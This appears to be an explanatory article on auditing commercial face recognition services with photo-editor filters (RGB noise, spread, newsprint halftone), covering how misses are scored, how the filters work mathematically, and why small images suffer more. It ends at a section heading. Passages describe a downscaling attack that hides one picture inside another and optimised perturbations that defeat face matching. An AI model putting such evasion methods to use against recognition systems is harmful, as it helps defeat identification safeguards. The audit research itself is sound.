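# Testing commercial face recognition with simple image filters: RGB noise, spread and newsprint halftone

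## What face services do and what a filter test measures

Companies run commercial face recognition services on their own computers and sell access to them over the internet. A customer sends a photograph, and the service returns data on where the faces are, how old the people look, whether they are smiling, and in some cases who they are. Amazon sells Rekognition, Microsoft sells Azure Face, the Chinese company Megvii sells Face++, and Google offers face detection through its cloud business. Facebook built its own system for the photographs its users upload.

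Researchers outside these companies have tested the services with photographs they deliberately degraded, often using only the filters in a photo editor. A filter here is a fixed transformation of the image, such as adding grain, that the tester applies without knowing anything about the system being tested. At some strengths, some filters make a service miss faces that a person still sees. The significance of such a result depends on which of the service's tasks failed and how the tester counted the failures.

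### From photograph to answer

*Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016), a study of Facebook, describes the five steps of a traditional recognition system. When someone uploads a family photo, the system first runs face detection, which searches the whole picture and draws a rectangle, called the bounding box, around each candidate face. It then estimates the position of keypoints such as the eyes, nose and mouth within each box. A normalisation step uses those points to warp each face onto a standard frame, so that a tilted face in the background and a frontal one in the foreground end up in the same size and position. The system then computes a list of numbers, called features, from this standardised crop. Finally, it compares the features with stored models of known people, such as the uploader's friends, and proposes a name. Somebody must already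 have supplied pictures of those people, a stage called enrolment.

Outsiders cannot see whether today's commercial systems keep these steps separate, but the suppliers' interfaces divide the work similarly, into detection, analysis and matching.

Detection determines whether an image contains a face and where. For each face, Azure Face returns the pixel coordinates of a rectangle and, on request, 27 landmark points. According to Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, the service does not detect faces smaller than 36 by 36 pixels, and this minimum rises in proportion for images larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels.

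Face analysis predicts attributes of a face that the service has already found. According to *FaceDetail* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Rekognition can return an estimated age range, predicted gender, apparent emotions, and whether there is a smile, a beard or glasses for each face. Most of these predictions come with a confidence level.

Face matching means either checking whether two photographs show the same person or searching a gallery for one person. Face++ sells these as separate functions, "compare" and "search", alongside its "detect" function, and sets a separate monthly allowance of free calls for each.

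In everyday speech "face recognition" means matching, but the research literature also uses the term for finding a face and labelling its attributes. For example, the best-known filter test, *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021), has "Face Recognition Systems" in its subtitle and refers to images that the services "identified", but it tested whether the services found a face and how they labelled its gender, age and smile. It left matching for later work, so its figures don't directly measure how often a filter would stop a service from naming someone.

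### When the service misses the face

Every later step works on the output of detection, so a face that detection misses is not analyzed further. The sample program in AWS's *偵測映像中的人臉* ("Detecting faces in an image") sends a picture to Rekognition, receives a list of faces, and prints the age range, gender and smile of each. If the list is empty, the program prints no attributes, so a missed face results in no gender guess rather than a wrong one. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* that any unfairness in detection carries over to recognition and emotion prediction, however good those later components are.

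A failure to identify a face is easier to repair than a failure to detect one. Wilber and colleagues point out that when Facebook's system found a face but could not name it, the site could prompt the uploader's friends to fill in the name. When it found no face, there was generally no prompt, and nothing looked odd because people often upload pictures without faces. They concentrated on detection partly for this reason and partly because a recognition system cannot learn anything about a face it never detects.

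A face service can also detect a face with low confidence, a result between a clean detection and a miss. Rekognition gives each box a confidence level that it contains a face. According to AWS's *detect-faces* documentation, the service may miss faces that are obscured or turned away from the camera, or report them with lower confidence. Azure Face can also rate the visual noise in a face from zero to one. It rates only detected faces, which limits the rating's use in a filter test because there is no rating where the noise did the most damage.

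### Counting the misses

When a service returns no gender for a photograph, the tester can either drop the photograph or count it as an error. Dropping it would inflate the service's score. A service that found ten faces in a thousand filtered photographs and labelled all ten correctly would score 100 per cent. Counting misses as errors means dividing the number of correct labels by the total number of photographs sent.

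Jaiswal and colleagues do not state how they score undetected faces, but one result reveals it. In a set of 1,600 celebrity portraits treated with RGB noise (random values added to the colour channels), Rekognition found 20 faces, and they report its gender accuracy as 1.5 per cent. They must have divided by the full 1,600, because a single correct answer out of 20 would already make 5 per cent. Even so, 1.5 per cent of 1,600 is 24, which is more correct labels than faces found, so one of the two figures probably contains a small error. Either way, the low score reflects missed faces and has almost nothing to do with confusing men and women, since random guessing would get about half right in a set with equal numbers of both.

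Missed faces can also lower the accuracy figure for unfiltered photographs. On a sample of 7,000 images from FairFace, a collection of faces from seven ethnic groups, Azure Face found 5,717 faces and reached a gender accuracy of about 80 per cent. If misses count as errors there too, the service correctly labelled roughly 98 per cent of the faces it found, and nearly all of its gender errors were failures to detect a face. An accuracy figure from a filter test is hard to interpret without the detection rate, the share of submitted images in which the service finds a face.

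For the other attributes, the tester has to choose a tolerance or cut-off. Jaiswal and colleagues accepted an age within four years of the true one. Rekognition returns an age range, while the other two services return a single number, so they used the middle of Rekognition's range. For smiles, they set the cut-off at half of each confidence scale for Face++ and Azure Face, and used Rekognition's yes-or-no label directly. Changing these thresholds would change the age and smile scores even if the services stayed the same.

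Tests of detection alone need a different rule, because a box can be roughly right. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000, which gives a score of one third. Wilber and colleagues counted a face as found if any of Facebook's boxes scored above 10 per cent against a reference box, so a box with this score would pass. Dooley and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent, and the same box would fail at all of them.

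Dooley and colleagues also compared the boxes for each degraded photograph with the service's own output for the unaltered version, which they treated as the truth. This isolates the effect of the degradation, which was their aim, and makes it easier to compare services that differ in accuracy on unaltered photographs. But the score measures how stable the output is, not whether it is correct, so a service isn't penalized for missing the same face in both versions. On the FairFace sample, the 1,283 faces that Azure Face missed in the unfiltered pictures would not affect such a score as long as the service also missed them in the filtered ones.

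### Why the testing comes from outside

An audit is a test by outsiders who send images to a service and record the answers. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that audits are the only way to measure bias in commercial face systems, because suppliers do not open their algorithms to inspection and the field has no established practice of publishing model cards (standard descriptions of a model's purpose and its performance on different groups). An audit can show that a service fails on noisy pictures of certain people, but explaining why would require access to the training data or the model.

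Getting access to a face service mostly takes programming and money. Dooley and colleagues ran about five million images through three commercial and three academic detectors, and the experiments cost them $17,507.55. Free access is limited. Since January 2026 Face++ has advertised 500 free detection calls a month to overseas users. At that rate, it would take ten months to test the 1,600 celebrity portraits in *Two-Face* in three versions each. Facebook sold no such service, so Wilber and colleagues used the sandbox accounts that it gave to app developers. They uploaded more than 19,000 images and read the face boxes from the site's photo viewer. Facebook exposed no confidence scores there, so they could record only whether each face was detected.

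Audit results also go out of date, because suppliers replace the models behind an unchanged product name. Microsoft's change log for Azure Face lists new detection models in June 2019 and February 2021, and new recognition models in March 2019, April 2020 and February 2021. Customers choose the model version in the request, so an auditor can at least report which one was tested. Dooley and colleagues found that, of the three suppliers they tested, only Microsoft stated when its model had been released. Newer models are not always more accurate. Jaiswal and colleagues repeated an earlier audit on the same unfiltered celebrity portraits and found age prediction more than 15 points less accurate than before at both Amazon and Microsoft.

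### Three kinds of altered image

Researchers can use three kinds of damaged images to test how robust a vision system is, and each kind supports different conclusions.

An optimised adversarial example is an image altered to make a specific model give a wrong output. The attacker searches for a change to the pixels, usually one too small to notice, that causes the error. This search requires either access to the model's internals or many queries to the model. A successful attack shows that a damaging change exists, but not that one would ever occur by accident.

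Common corruptions are standardised imitations of ordinary image damage. Dooley and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for general image recognition. The set has 15 corruptions in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 degraded versions of every photograph. The corruptions are not tuned to any model. Different teams can compare their results because the methods for producing the corruptions are public.

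Off-the-shelf filters are the effects in programs such as GIMP, a free image editor. In the notation above, the user applies a transformation T at strength s and submits T(x, s), choosing T without using f. Filters are like the corruptions in that respect, but they have no agreed severity scale. The user sets the strength by hand, and a setting that barely marks a large photograph may badly degrade a small one.

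Jaiswal and colleagues call their GIMP-filtered images "adversarial" and their study an "adversarial audit", although they did not optimise the images against any of the services. They define an adversarial attack more loosely, as any noise that a tester adds on purpose to see how well a system withstands it. This covers everything from simple edits in GIMP to methods built on game theory and deep learning. They chose simple edits because they wanted tools that people outside universities could use, and distortions that could stand in for real ones, such as grainy social-media effects, images from surveillance cameras with dirty lenses or too much zoom, and scans of old newspapers. They leave attacks designed to fool these particular systems to future work.

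The label "adversarial" has caused some confusion. Dooley and colleagues, who study what they call natural noise and explicitly exclude adversarial noise, describe the earlier audit of gender, age and smile labels as work on adversarial noise. But GIMP's RGB noise filter adds normally distributed random values to the picture. This is Gaussian noise, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Wilber and colleagues had tested Gaussian noise on Facebook years before and called it a filter. The implementations differ in detail, but the operation is similar enough to make the three studies more relevant to one another than their terms suggest. None of these tests searched for a service's weak points, so a service that withstands a GIMP filter may still fail against an optimised attack.

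### Which services still exist

The published audits date from 2016 to 2022, and by 2026 some of their tests are no longer possible.

In 2026, AWS still lists age range, gender, smile and emotions among the attributes that customers can request from Amazon Rekognition.

Microsoft has withdrawn the most features. On June 21, 2022, it closed Azure Face's prediction of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup to new customers, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using it. Its stated reasons included the risk of stereotyping and discrimination and, for emotion, the lack of an agreed definition. It also began to require approval for facial recognition, but left detection open to everyone. Microsoft now describes only emotion and gender as retired. The other attributes are "limited", and customers with a responsible use can request them by email. The change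 log, whose latest entry is from March 2026, gives no date for this change. The documentation now opens with a warning that the Face service is available only to "Microsoft managed customers and partners", which seems to conflict with the 2022 promise to keep detection open. An outsider could not repeat the gender test on Azure Face.

Face++'s *Face Attributes* still offers age, gender, smile intensity, emotion and a beauty score. The company was still in business on March 30, 2026, when it told customers that it was dropping PayPal as a payment option.

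The evidence for Google is more indirect. Google Cloud deprecated celebrity recognition, a form of matching, in its Vision product on September 16, 2024 and set the shutdown for September 16, 2025. The list of withdrawn features does not include ordinary face detection, which suggests that Google still sells the function Dooley and colleagues tested. Google's separate video service can report whether a person is smiling, but the attributes in Google Cloud's *Face detection* do not include gender or age.

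Facebook's system is the only one that auditors can no longer test in its old form. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in November 2021 that it would shut down face recognition on the site, so the 2016 measurements can't be repeated.

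## What RGB noise, spread and newsprint do to an image

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. On a scale from 0 (none of a colour) to 1 (the most the file can hold), (0, 0, 0) is black, (1, 1, 1) is white, and equal values in between are greys. RGB noise changes these values at random, spread moves pixels to nearby positions, and newsprint redraws the image as a pattern of dots.

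GIMP runs the filters through GEGL, an open-source image-processing library. GEGL's code differs from GIMP's manual in a few places and has changed over the years, so the number in a filter's dialog box does not fully determine the result. Jaiswal and colleagues set RGB noise to 0.8, spread to 50 and newsprint's cell width to 20 pixels for the large studio portraits in the Chicago Face Database. For the much smaller celebrity and FairFace images, they lowered RGB noise to 0.5 and spread to 8, and did not use newsprint.

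### RGB noise

The RGB noise filter adds a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, to each channel of each pixel. Most changes are small and a few are large, which gives the picture a natural-looking grain.

The setting runs from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of the noise is half the set value, according to GIMP's *RGB Noise*. The code that Nicco (2012), in *Noise-rgb Operation*, contributed to GEGL gives the same result, because it multiplies a draw of standard deviation 1 by the setting and then by 0.5. *Two-Face* used settings of 0.8 and 0.5, which give standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.25. Someone who repeated the test in another program and entered 0.8 as the standard deviation would add noise twice as strong.

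Four switches change what the same number does.

"Independent RGB" gives each channel its own random draw, so a grey pixel may turn reddish or green. When it is off, all three channels of a pixel receive the same draw, so the grain varies mainly in brightness. The brightness grain is also stronger, because a shared error does not cancel when a program averages the channels into a grey value. Three independent errors partly cancel, which reduces a standard deviation of 0.4 to about 0.23.

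"Correlated noise" means that the noise depends on the pixel's own value, although the name sounds like the opposite of "independent". In this mode, the filter multiplies each channel by a random factor instead of adding to it, so dark areas stay dark and bright ones become grainier. Nicco's code does not halve the setting in this mode, so at 0.8 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 on a channel value of 0.10 and 0.72 on a value of 0.90.

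Kolås (2016), in *noise-rgb*, added the other two switches. Turning off "Gaussian distribution" replaces the normal distribution with a uniform one, which makes every value within a fixed range equally likely. At a setting of 0.8, the noise ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.23. "Linear RGB" determines the scale on which the filter adds the noise. Image files store brightness on a curve that assigns more values to dark tones, while linear values are proportional to the amount of light. Kolås turned it on by default, matching the earlier GEGL code, which had always worked in linear light.

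Jaiswal and colleagues list the noise level but not these switches or the GIMP version. The version can matter because a change in May 2018 by Ell (2018), in *noise-rgb*, accidentally made the filter skip every negative draw, so it could only brighten. The bug was noticed because the filter had no effect on a white layer, and Ell (2018), in *Issue #108*, fixed it that November. With the faulty code, a setting of 0.8 would leave half of the values unchanged and raise the average by about 0.16 before any clipping.

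### Clipping and the loss of contrast

A channel's value must stay between 0 and 1, so after adding the noise, Nicco's code clips the result, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Clipping shifts the average brightness because it cuts off more of the noise on one side than on the other.

If noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 is added to a dark pixel at 0.10, about 40 per cent of the draws push the pixel below zero, and clipping resets these to 0. Only about 1 per cent push it above 1. Clipping therefore reduces many of the downward errors but few of the upward ones, which raises the pixel's average to about 0.21. By symmetry, a bright pixel at 0.90 averages about 0.79, and only a pixel at exactly 0.50 keeps its original value on average.

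Clipping also shrinks the differences between neighbouring tones, which is the local contrast that makes an eyebrow visible against skin. Suppose that one pixel starts slightly brighter than another and both receive the same draw. If both results stay within range, the difference between them survives in full. If both are clipped to black or to white, it disappears. On average, the difference is multiplied by the probability that the noisy value stays within range. For a pixel of brightness x and noise of standard deviation σ, that probability is

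Φ((1 − x)/σ) − Φ(−x/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The results for the two noise settings in *Two-Face*, assuming normally distributed additive noise, are as follows.

| Original brightness | Average at setting 0.8 | Contrast multiplier at 0.8 | Average at setting 0.5 | Contrast multiplier at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
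| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

At the stronger setting, two dark regions at 0.10 and 0.20 average about 0.21 and 0.28, so the difference between them falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The same difference around mid-grey falls only to 0.08. Dark hair against dark skin, or a highlight on a pale forehead, therefore loses more contrast than detail in the middle tones does.

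Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces grain, since random errors tend to cancel, but it does not restore this contrast. In a mid-grey area at setting 0.8, the clipped values have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and averaging a hundred of them reduces that to about 0.03. The averages approach the clipped values in the table, not the original ones, so the two dark regions still differ by 0.06 however many pixels are averaged. Someone who knew the noise level could stretch the contrast afterwards, but this would also amplify any remaining noise.

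If the filter works in linear light, the table applies to linear values rather than the values stored in the file, and clipping is worse for most of a typical photograph. A mid-grey stored as 0.50 is only about 0.21 in linear light, so at setting 0.8 about 30 per cent of its noisy values fall below zero, compared with 11 per cent if the filter works on the stored values.

### Spread

According to GIMP's *Spread*, the spread filter swaps each pixel with another one nearby, introduces no new colours, and affects colour transitions but not plain areas. A uniform patch of cheek looks the same afterwards because the swapped pixels are identical.

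The spread filter, as Mazars (2013) rewrote it in *operations*, fills each position in the new image with a copy of a randomly chosen nearby pixel from the original, rather than swapping pixels. Because each choice is independent, some original pixels appear several times and roughly a third do not appear at all. A one-pixel-wide catchlight in the eye may therefore vanish or turn into several scattered dots.

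The user sets a horizontal and a vertical distance, each from 0 to 512 pixels with a default of 5, according to GEGL's *Noise Spread*. If the vertical distance is zero, pixels move only along their row, which would preserve the straight line of a closed mouth but make the sides of the nose ragged. Jaiswal and colleagues used the same distance in both directions.

A pixel can move at most about half the set distance. Mazars's code adds one to the setting, halves the result and rounds down, so a setting of 8 allows a move of at most 4 pixels along each axis and a setting of 50 allows at most 25. The code then picks a random distance within that limit and multiplies it by the sine or cosine of a random angle, which shortens most moves. The typical (root-mean-square) move along each axis is just under 2 pixels at setting 8 and about 10 at setting 50.

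This rounding also makes some settings identical, such as 7 and 8, which both allow 4 pixels. A user of GIMP 2.10.22 complained in *spread filter spreads with a positive bias, and ignores even numbers* that even settings had no effect of their own and that the picture drifted in one direction. The 2013 code would produce both problems. It always rounds displacements down, so on average it copies colours from about half a pixel above and to the left, which shifts the picture down and to the right.

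### Newsprint

A newspaper press simulates grey by printing dots of black ink on pale paper, which the eye blends into a tone from a normal reading distance. This technique, called halftoning, sacrifices fine detail to create the appearance of many tones.

The older edition of GIMP's *Newsprint* describes the filter as a clustered-dot dither. The filter divides the image into a grid and clusters the dark pixels in each cell into a single spot, instead of scattering them. The spot grows or shrinks with the tone. Wider cells make the pattern coarser. At a width of 20 pixels, one spot represents an area of 400 pixels. The screen angle rotates the grid, and Jaiswal and colleagues set it to 75 degrees for all colours.

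Kolås (2017) rewrote the filter for GEGL in *newsprint*. The code calculates each pixel's position within its rotated cell, then makes the pixel white if that position falls inside a shape whose size depends on the pixel's brightness, and black otherwise. On a uniform grey patch with a brightness of 0.50 and cells 20 pixels wide, the circular pattern puts a white disc about 14 pixels across in every cell, covering 157 of its 400 pixels. A pattern that changes from dots to diamonds produces white diamonds that touch their neighbours at the corners, so the patch becomes a tilted chessboard.

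The chessboard is half white, which matches the original tone, but the discs make the patch only 39 per cent white, which is too dark. The diamond pattern is also inexact at some levels. In the 2017 code, it turns a patch at 0.25 into one that is 39 per cent white, which is too light. Kolås (2017), in *newsprint*, revised the pattern a month later and warned that there might still be "gamma issues", meaning errors in how brightness maps to tone.

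This code tests each pixel's own brightness, not the average of its cell, so some detail smaller than a cell can survive. Pure black and pure white pixels stay unchanged wherever they fall in the grid. A thin black eyelash against bright skin may therefore still cut across a dot, while a faint wrinkle only slightly changes the outline of the dots.

For colour pictures, the filter can convert the image to the four printing inks (cyan, magenta, yellow and black), halftone each one separately and combine the results. Equal amounts of cyan, magenta and yellow make grey, and the black pullout setting controls how much of this grey the filter moves into the black ink. In the *newsprint* code (Kolås, 2019), the amount of black is the smallest of the three colour values multiplied by the pullout setting. At the 12 per cent that Jaiswal and colleagues chose, a grey made of 0.50 of each colour gets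 only 0.06 of black, so the coloured inks produce most of the darkness. With all inks at the same angle, their dots largely overlap, so skin appears as dark spots with coloured rims.

It is not clear which version of newsprint they used. Their description of the filter follows the older manual. Before Kolås's change in July 2019, the GEGL version had a fixed pullout of 40 per cent, so their setting of 12 per cent suggests they used either GIMP's older plug-in or a later GEGL release.

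### What each filter preserves

| | RGB noise | Spread | Newsprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tone | Moves towards the middle, most in shadows and highlights | Stays the same over areas wider than the pixel moves | Stays roughly the same over several cells, depending on the dot pattern |
| Edges | Stay in place, with less contrast and added grain | Become ragged bands, up to 8 pixels wide at setting 8 and 50 at setting 50 | Break into dots; strong black-and-white edges partly survive |
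| Fine texture | Disappears under the grain | Scatters into speckle | Gives way to the dot pattern |
| Colour | Becomes paler on average, with coloured speckle if the channels are independent | Keeps its original values in new positions | Survives only as a mixture of ink dots |

Of the three filters, only RGB noise systematically reduces the contrast between large areas, such as dark eye sockets and a bright forehead. Clipping causes this by pulling the average of each channel towards the middle, which also dulls colour. At setting 0.8, a skin tone of (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) averages about (0.72, 0.58, 0.50), and the gap between red and blue shrinks by about a quarter.

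Averaging neighboring pixels in a spread image gives roughly a blurred version of the original, with the large light and dark areas intact. Averaging a newsprint image over whole cells does much the same. However, the regular newsprint dots add strong edges that were not in the photograph, and a face detector that relies on small-scale edges would encounter them across the entire face.

### The conditions that the filters imitate

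Jaiswal and colleagues used RGB noise to represent the grainy effects that imitate old analogue cameras in apps such as Instagram and Snapchat. They were concerned that the edited pictures remain available to the platforms and to followers, who could use them to train or test face recognition. The noise resembles film grain, but at setting 0.8 it pushes about one in five mid-grey values to pure black or full brightness. Few people would choose an effect that strong for a portrait.

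Spread represents a dirty or zoomed surveillance camera. Jaiswal and colleagues describe zooming as spreading out the pixels of an image, but the filter only loosely resembles either condition. A dirty lens mixes light from neighbouring points before it reaches the sensor, and digital zoom enlarges pixels or fills in values between them. Both tend to leave a smooth or blocky picture, whereas spread leaves sharp speckle. Spread matches them most closely at a large scale, where it blurs the image.

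The newsprint filter stands in for compressed scans of newspapers and ordinary photographic prints. As an example of such scans, Jaiswal and colleagues link to the Election Commission of India's online collection of candidates' affidavits. The filter reproduces halftone dots but not the effects of the paper, scanner or compression. The current edition of GIMP's *Newsprint* describes it as a simulation of how printing looks, not as a tool for preparing images for print. Ordinary photographic prints have no halftone dots, so the newsprint results apply most directly to scans of newspapers and other halftone printing.

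## Why small face images lose more

The same filter setting does more damage to a small face than to a large one. All three filters work on a scale of pixels, and the eyes, nose and mouth span fewer pixels in a small face. Jaiswal and colleagues used weaker settings on the 128-pixel celebrity portraits and the 224-pixel FairFace images because even people could not recognise those faces with stronger noise. They used stronger settings on the Chicago Face Database, whose portraits measure 2444 by 1718 pixels.

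### Averaging cancels noise in large faces

RGB noise gives every pixel its own random error. Suppose a program then shrinks the photograph by a factor of k along each side, replacing each block of k by k pixels with its average. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their sum over the block has a variance of k²σ². The average is this sum divided by k², so its variance is k²σ²/k⁴ = σ²/k². The standard deviation of the noise therefore falls from σ to σ/k.

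Averaging neighbouring pixels in a large photograph reduces noise but preserves the face, because those pixels have nearly the same tone. Averaging 25 adjacent pixels of cheek gives roughly the tone of the cheek and cuts the noise to a fifth.

Face models usually take inputs of a fixed size, often 112 by 112 pixels. The Chicago faces fill only part of their frame, so the table below covers three possible face widths. The starting noise is the standard deviation in a mid-grey area after clipping, assuming the filter works on the stored pixel values.

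| Face width in pixels | RGB noise setting | Noise before shrinking | Shrink factor k | Noise at 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| 224 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 3.57 | 0.09 |
| 600 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 5.36 | 0.06 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 7.14 | 0.05 |

The large portraits start with more noise but end with much less. For example, a cheek and the shaded side of a nose might differ in brightness by 0.10 in the middle tones. In the 600-pixel face, clipping reduces this difference to about 0.08, which is still larger than the remaining noise of 0.06. In the 128-pixel face, the difference stays close to 0.10, but the noise is twice that. A face filtered at 0.8 would end up as noisy as the 128-pixel face filtered at 0.5 only if it were about 174 pixels wide.

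The σ/k rule is exact only when k is a whole number. When a program shrinks a face from 128 to 112 pixels by averaging over area, it has to blend parts of neighbouring pixels, which reduces the noise to about 0.15 instead of 0.21 and slightly blurs the face. The 128-pixel face would still have more than twice the noise of the 600-pixel one.

*Two-Face* counted detections, and a service detects a face before cropping it, so any shrinking that helps detection must apply to the whole picture. According to AWS's *Image specifications*, Rekognition resizes images internally to predefined ranges that suit the model, and two sizes of the same picture may give different results. If a detector shrank every large image to 640 pixels across, a Chicago portrait would shrink by a factor of 3.8 and its noise would fall from 0.33 to about 0.09. A 128-pixel image would not shrink, and enlarging it would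 only make the grain coarser.

A neural network can also average pixels without resizing the image, because its layers combine neighbouring pixels. An eye in a 600-pixel face contains 22 times as many pixels as the same eye in a 128-pixel face. A detector working at full resolution could use all of them to cancel noise, if it has learned to combine pixels over areas that large.

### Resizers that skip pixels

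Shrinking an image removes noise only if the resizing method averages pixels, and some methods read just a few. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes the usual methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single pixel, bilinear interpolation combines a 2-by-2 square, and bicubic interpolation combines a 4-by-4 square. When a 600-pixel face shrinks to 112 pixels, each new pixel replaces about 29 old ones, but plain bilinear interpolation reads only four of them.

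*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes an attack that works because this resizing method ignores the other pixels. The attacker works out which four pixels the resizer will read for each new pixel and replaces their values with those of a different picture. A person looking at the full-size file sees mostly the original image, while the model receives the hidden one.

Plain bilinear interpolation leaves between half and all of the noise, depending on where the new pixel falls among the four old ones. It typically leaves about two thirds, however large the photograph is. With this method, the large Chicago portraits would keep noise of about 0.22 at any of the three widths, more than the 0.16 left in the 128-pixel faces.

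A reduction by exactly two is an exception, because each new pixel falls in the middle of four old ones and weights them equally. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) demonstrates this with a pattern that brightens one pixel and darkens the next by the same amount. At this reduction, area averaging and plain bilinear interpolation both remove the pattern completely. A 224-pixel face reduced to 112 pixels would therefore lose half its noise with either method.

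Many programs use antialiasing, which avoids skipping pixels by reading a wider area as the reduction grows. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that the Python imaging library PIL does this for its bilinear and bicubic methods, and that TensorFlow does it if the user turns on an option. Area averaging adapted to the reduction in every library compared. But the PyTorch and TensorFlow settings that researchers used to score image generators read an area of fixed width. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed test of image-loading software, still used bilinear resizing with antialiasing explicitly switched off in some of its pipelines.

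AWS does not say which resizing method Rekognition uses. Amazon and Microsoft found a face in all 597 Chicago portraits despite RGB noise at 0.8, which suggests that some averaging takes place, either during resizing or inside the detector. However, these portraits are frontal and evenly lit, which makes the faces easier to detect.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, found that the interpolation method made little difference. They altered 3,000 celebrity portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels with three optimised attacks meant to prevent face matching, then shrank the results in four ways. Among other things, they measured the similarity between the model's features for a portrait and for its altered copy, where 1 means that the attack changed nothing. The attack LowKey, prepared with area averaging,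 had a strong effect whether the recognition system used area averaging (similarity −0.59) or nearest-neighbour interpolation (−0.48). Changing the face detector mattered far more, and cut one attack's success rate from 100 to 22 per cent. The detectors crop faces differently, and the noise was fitted to one particular crop.

This result does not carry over to RGB noise. Croft and colleagues applied antialiasing where relevant, so their bilinear and bicubic methods also averaged pixels. More importantly, an attack that computes its changes through an averaging resizer tends to shift the pixels in a block in the same direction, so averaging cancels little of the change. RGB noise shifts each pixel independently, so averaging cancels more of it.

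In one of their combinations, averaging almost erased an attack made of isolated changes. They prepared the attack, called MIM, through nearest-neighbour interpolation, so only the pixels that the resizer read could affect the model. The similarity was 0.87 when the recognition system used the same method and 0.99 with each of the other three. The other two attacks still worked after the same change of method. They blur or rotate the picture while searching for the noise, which probably spreads their changes over neighbouring pixels.

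### How many pixels a service needs

Averaging reduces resolution, and suppliers publish figures for the resolution a face needs. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* recommends images of at least 640 by 480 pixels, warns of more missed faces below 320 by 240, and gives 80 pixels as the minimum for an image side. Amazon trained the system on faces larger than 32 pixels. For cameras, AWS's *Recommendations for camera setup (image and video)* recommends faces of 50 by 50 pixels in frames up to 1920 by 1080, and larger faces in larger frames. It adds that enlarging a low-resolution image does not help face search, because it creates artefacts.

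Microsoft's 36-pixel minimum rises in proportion for large frames, so for the Chicago portraits it would be 46 to 57 pixels, depending on whether the rule uses the frame's width or height. The service may shrink large pictures before searching them, which would explain the proportional rule. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* recommends 1600 by 1200 pixels for face detection and describes the distance between the eyes as the most important factor.

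The minimum face size varies among other services. Tencent Cloud ignores faces below 34 pixels by default, while Huawei Cloud requires more than 80 for *DetectFace* and recommends at least 120.

Both small sets in *Two-Face* fall below the image sizes that Amazon and Google recommend, but their faces are probably well above most of the minimum face sizes. Without filters, Amazon and Face++ found all 1,600 of the 128-pixel celebrity faces, and Microsoft found 1,590. Small size alone therefore did not cause the misses, but it left the services with fewer pixels to average over.

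A detector would have to average blocks of 4 by 4 pixels to reduce the noise in a 128-pixel face from 0.24 to 0.06, the level of the 600-pixel face in the table. That would leave a face 32 pixels wide, which is below Microsoft's minimum and at the edge of what Amazon trained on. The same averaging would leave a 224-pixel face 56 pixels wide, above both suppliers' figures. The minimums apply to ordinary photographs, so they are only a rough guide to how far a detector can average a noisy one.

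### Halftone cells and moved pixels

Newsprint adds no random noise to average away, so the number of halftone cells across the face is a better measure of the damage. With 20-pixel cells, a 128-pixel image is 6.4 cells wide and a 224-pixel image is 11.2 cells wide. A Chicago face 400 to 800 pixels wide would be 20 to 40 cells wide.

Psychologists have studied similar limits in people by dividing portraits into uniform square blocks. Harmon and Julesz (1973), in *Masking in Visual Recognition*, used a block portrait of Abraham Lincoln that becomes easier to recognise when the viewer squints at it or blurs it. Blurring removes the sharp edges of the blocks, which hide the coarse pattern of the face. They found that unwanted detail interferes most when its scale is close to that of the information it covers. Bachmann (1991) found that people could identify faces about as well with 18 blocks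 across the face as with 74, but much less well with 15.

By that standard, the 128-pixel and 224-pixel images have too few cells for people to identify someone reliably, while the Chicago portraits have enough. This fits Jaiswal and colleagues' decision to leave newsprint out for the small sets, which it had heavily distorted. The comparison is loose, because newsprint preserves some detail smaller than a cell, and detecting a face takes less detail than identifying the person. The finding about scale probably applies more directly. When about six dots span a face, each is close in size to the eyes and mouth, whereas 30 dots form a much finer pattern that a viewer can blur away.

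Narrower cells help only up to a point, because they can show fewer levels of grey. Fitting 30 cells across a 128-pixel face would require cells about 4 pixels wide. Each cell would contain 16 pixels, each either black or white, so it could show at most 17 levels of grey for one ink.

The severity of spread depends on how far the pixels move relative to the width of the face. At setting 8, the typical move is just under 2 pixels, or about 1.5 per cent of the width of a 128-pixel face and 0.9 per cent of a 224-pixel one. At setting 50, the typical move is 10 pixels, or 1.7 per cent of the width of a 600-pixel face. The lower setting therefore made spread about equally severe on the celebrity and Chicago portraits. At setting 50, pixels in the 128-pixel faces would typically have moved 8 per cent of the face's width and at most 20 per cent, enough to scatter an eye across the area around it.

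Reducing RGB noise from 0.8 to 0.5 did not compensate for size in the same way. Matching the effect of 0.8 on a 600-pixel face would have required about 0.17 on a 128-pixel face, ignoring clipping. This may partly explain why RGB noise caused so many more misses than spread on the celebrity portraits.

### Testing the account on the published detections

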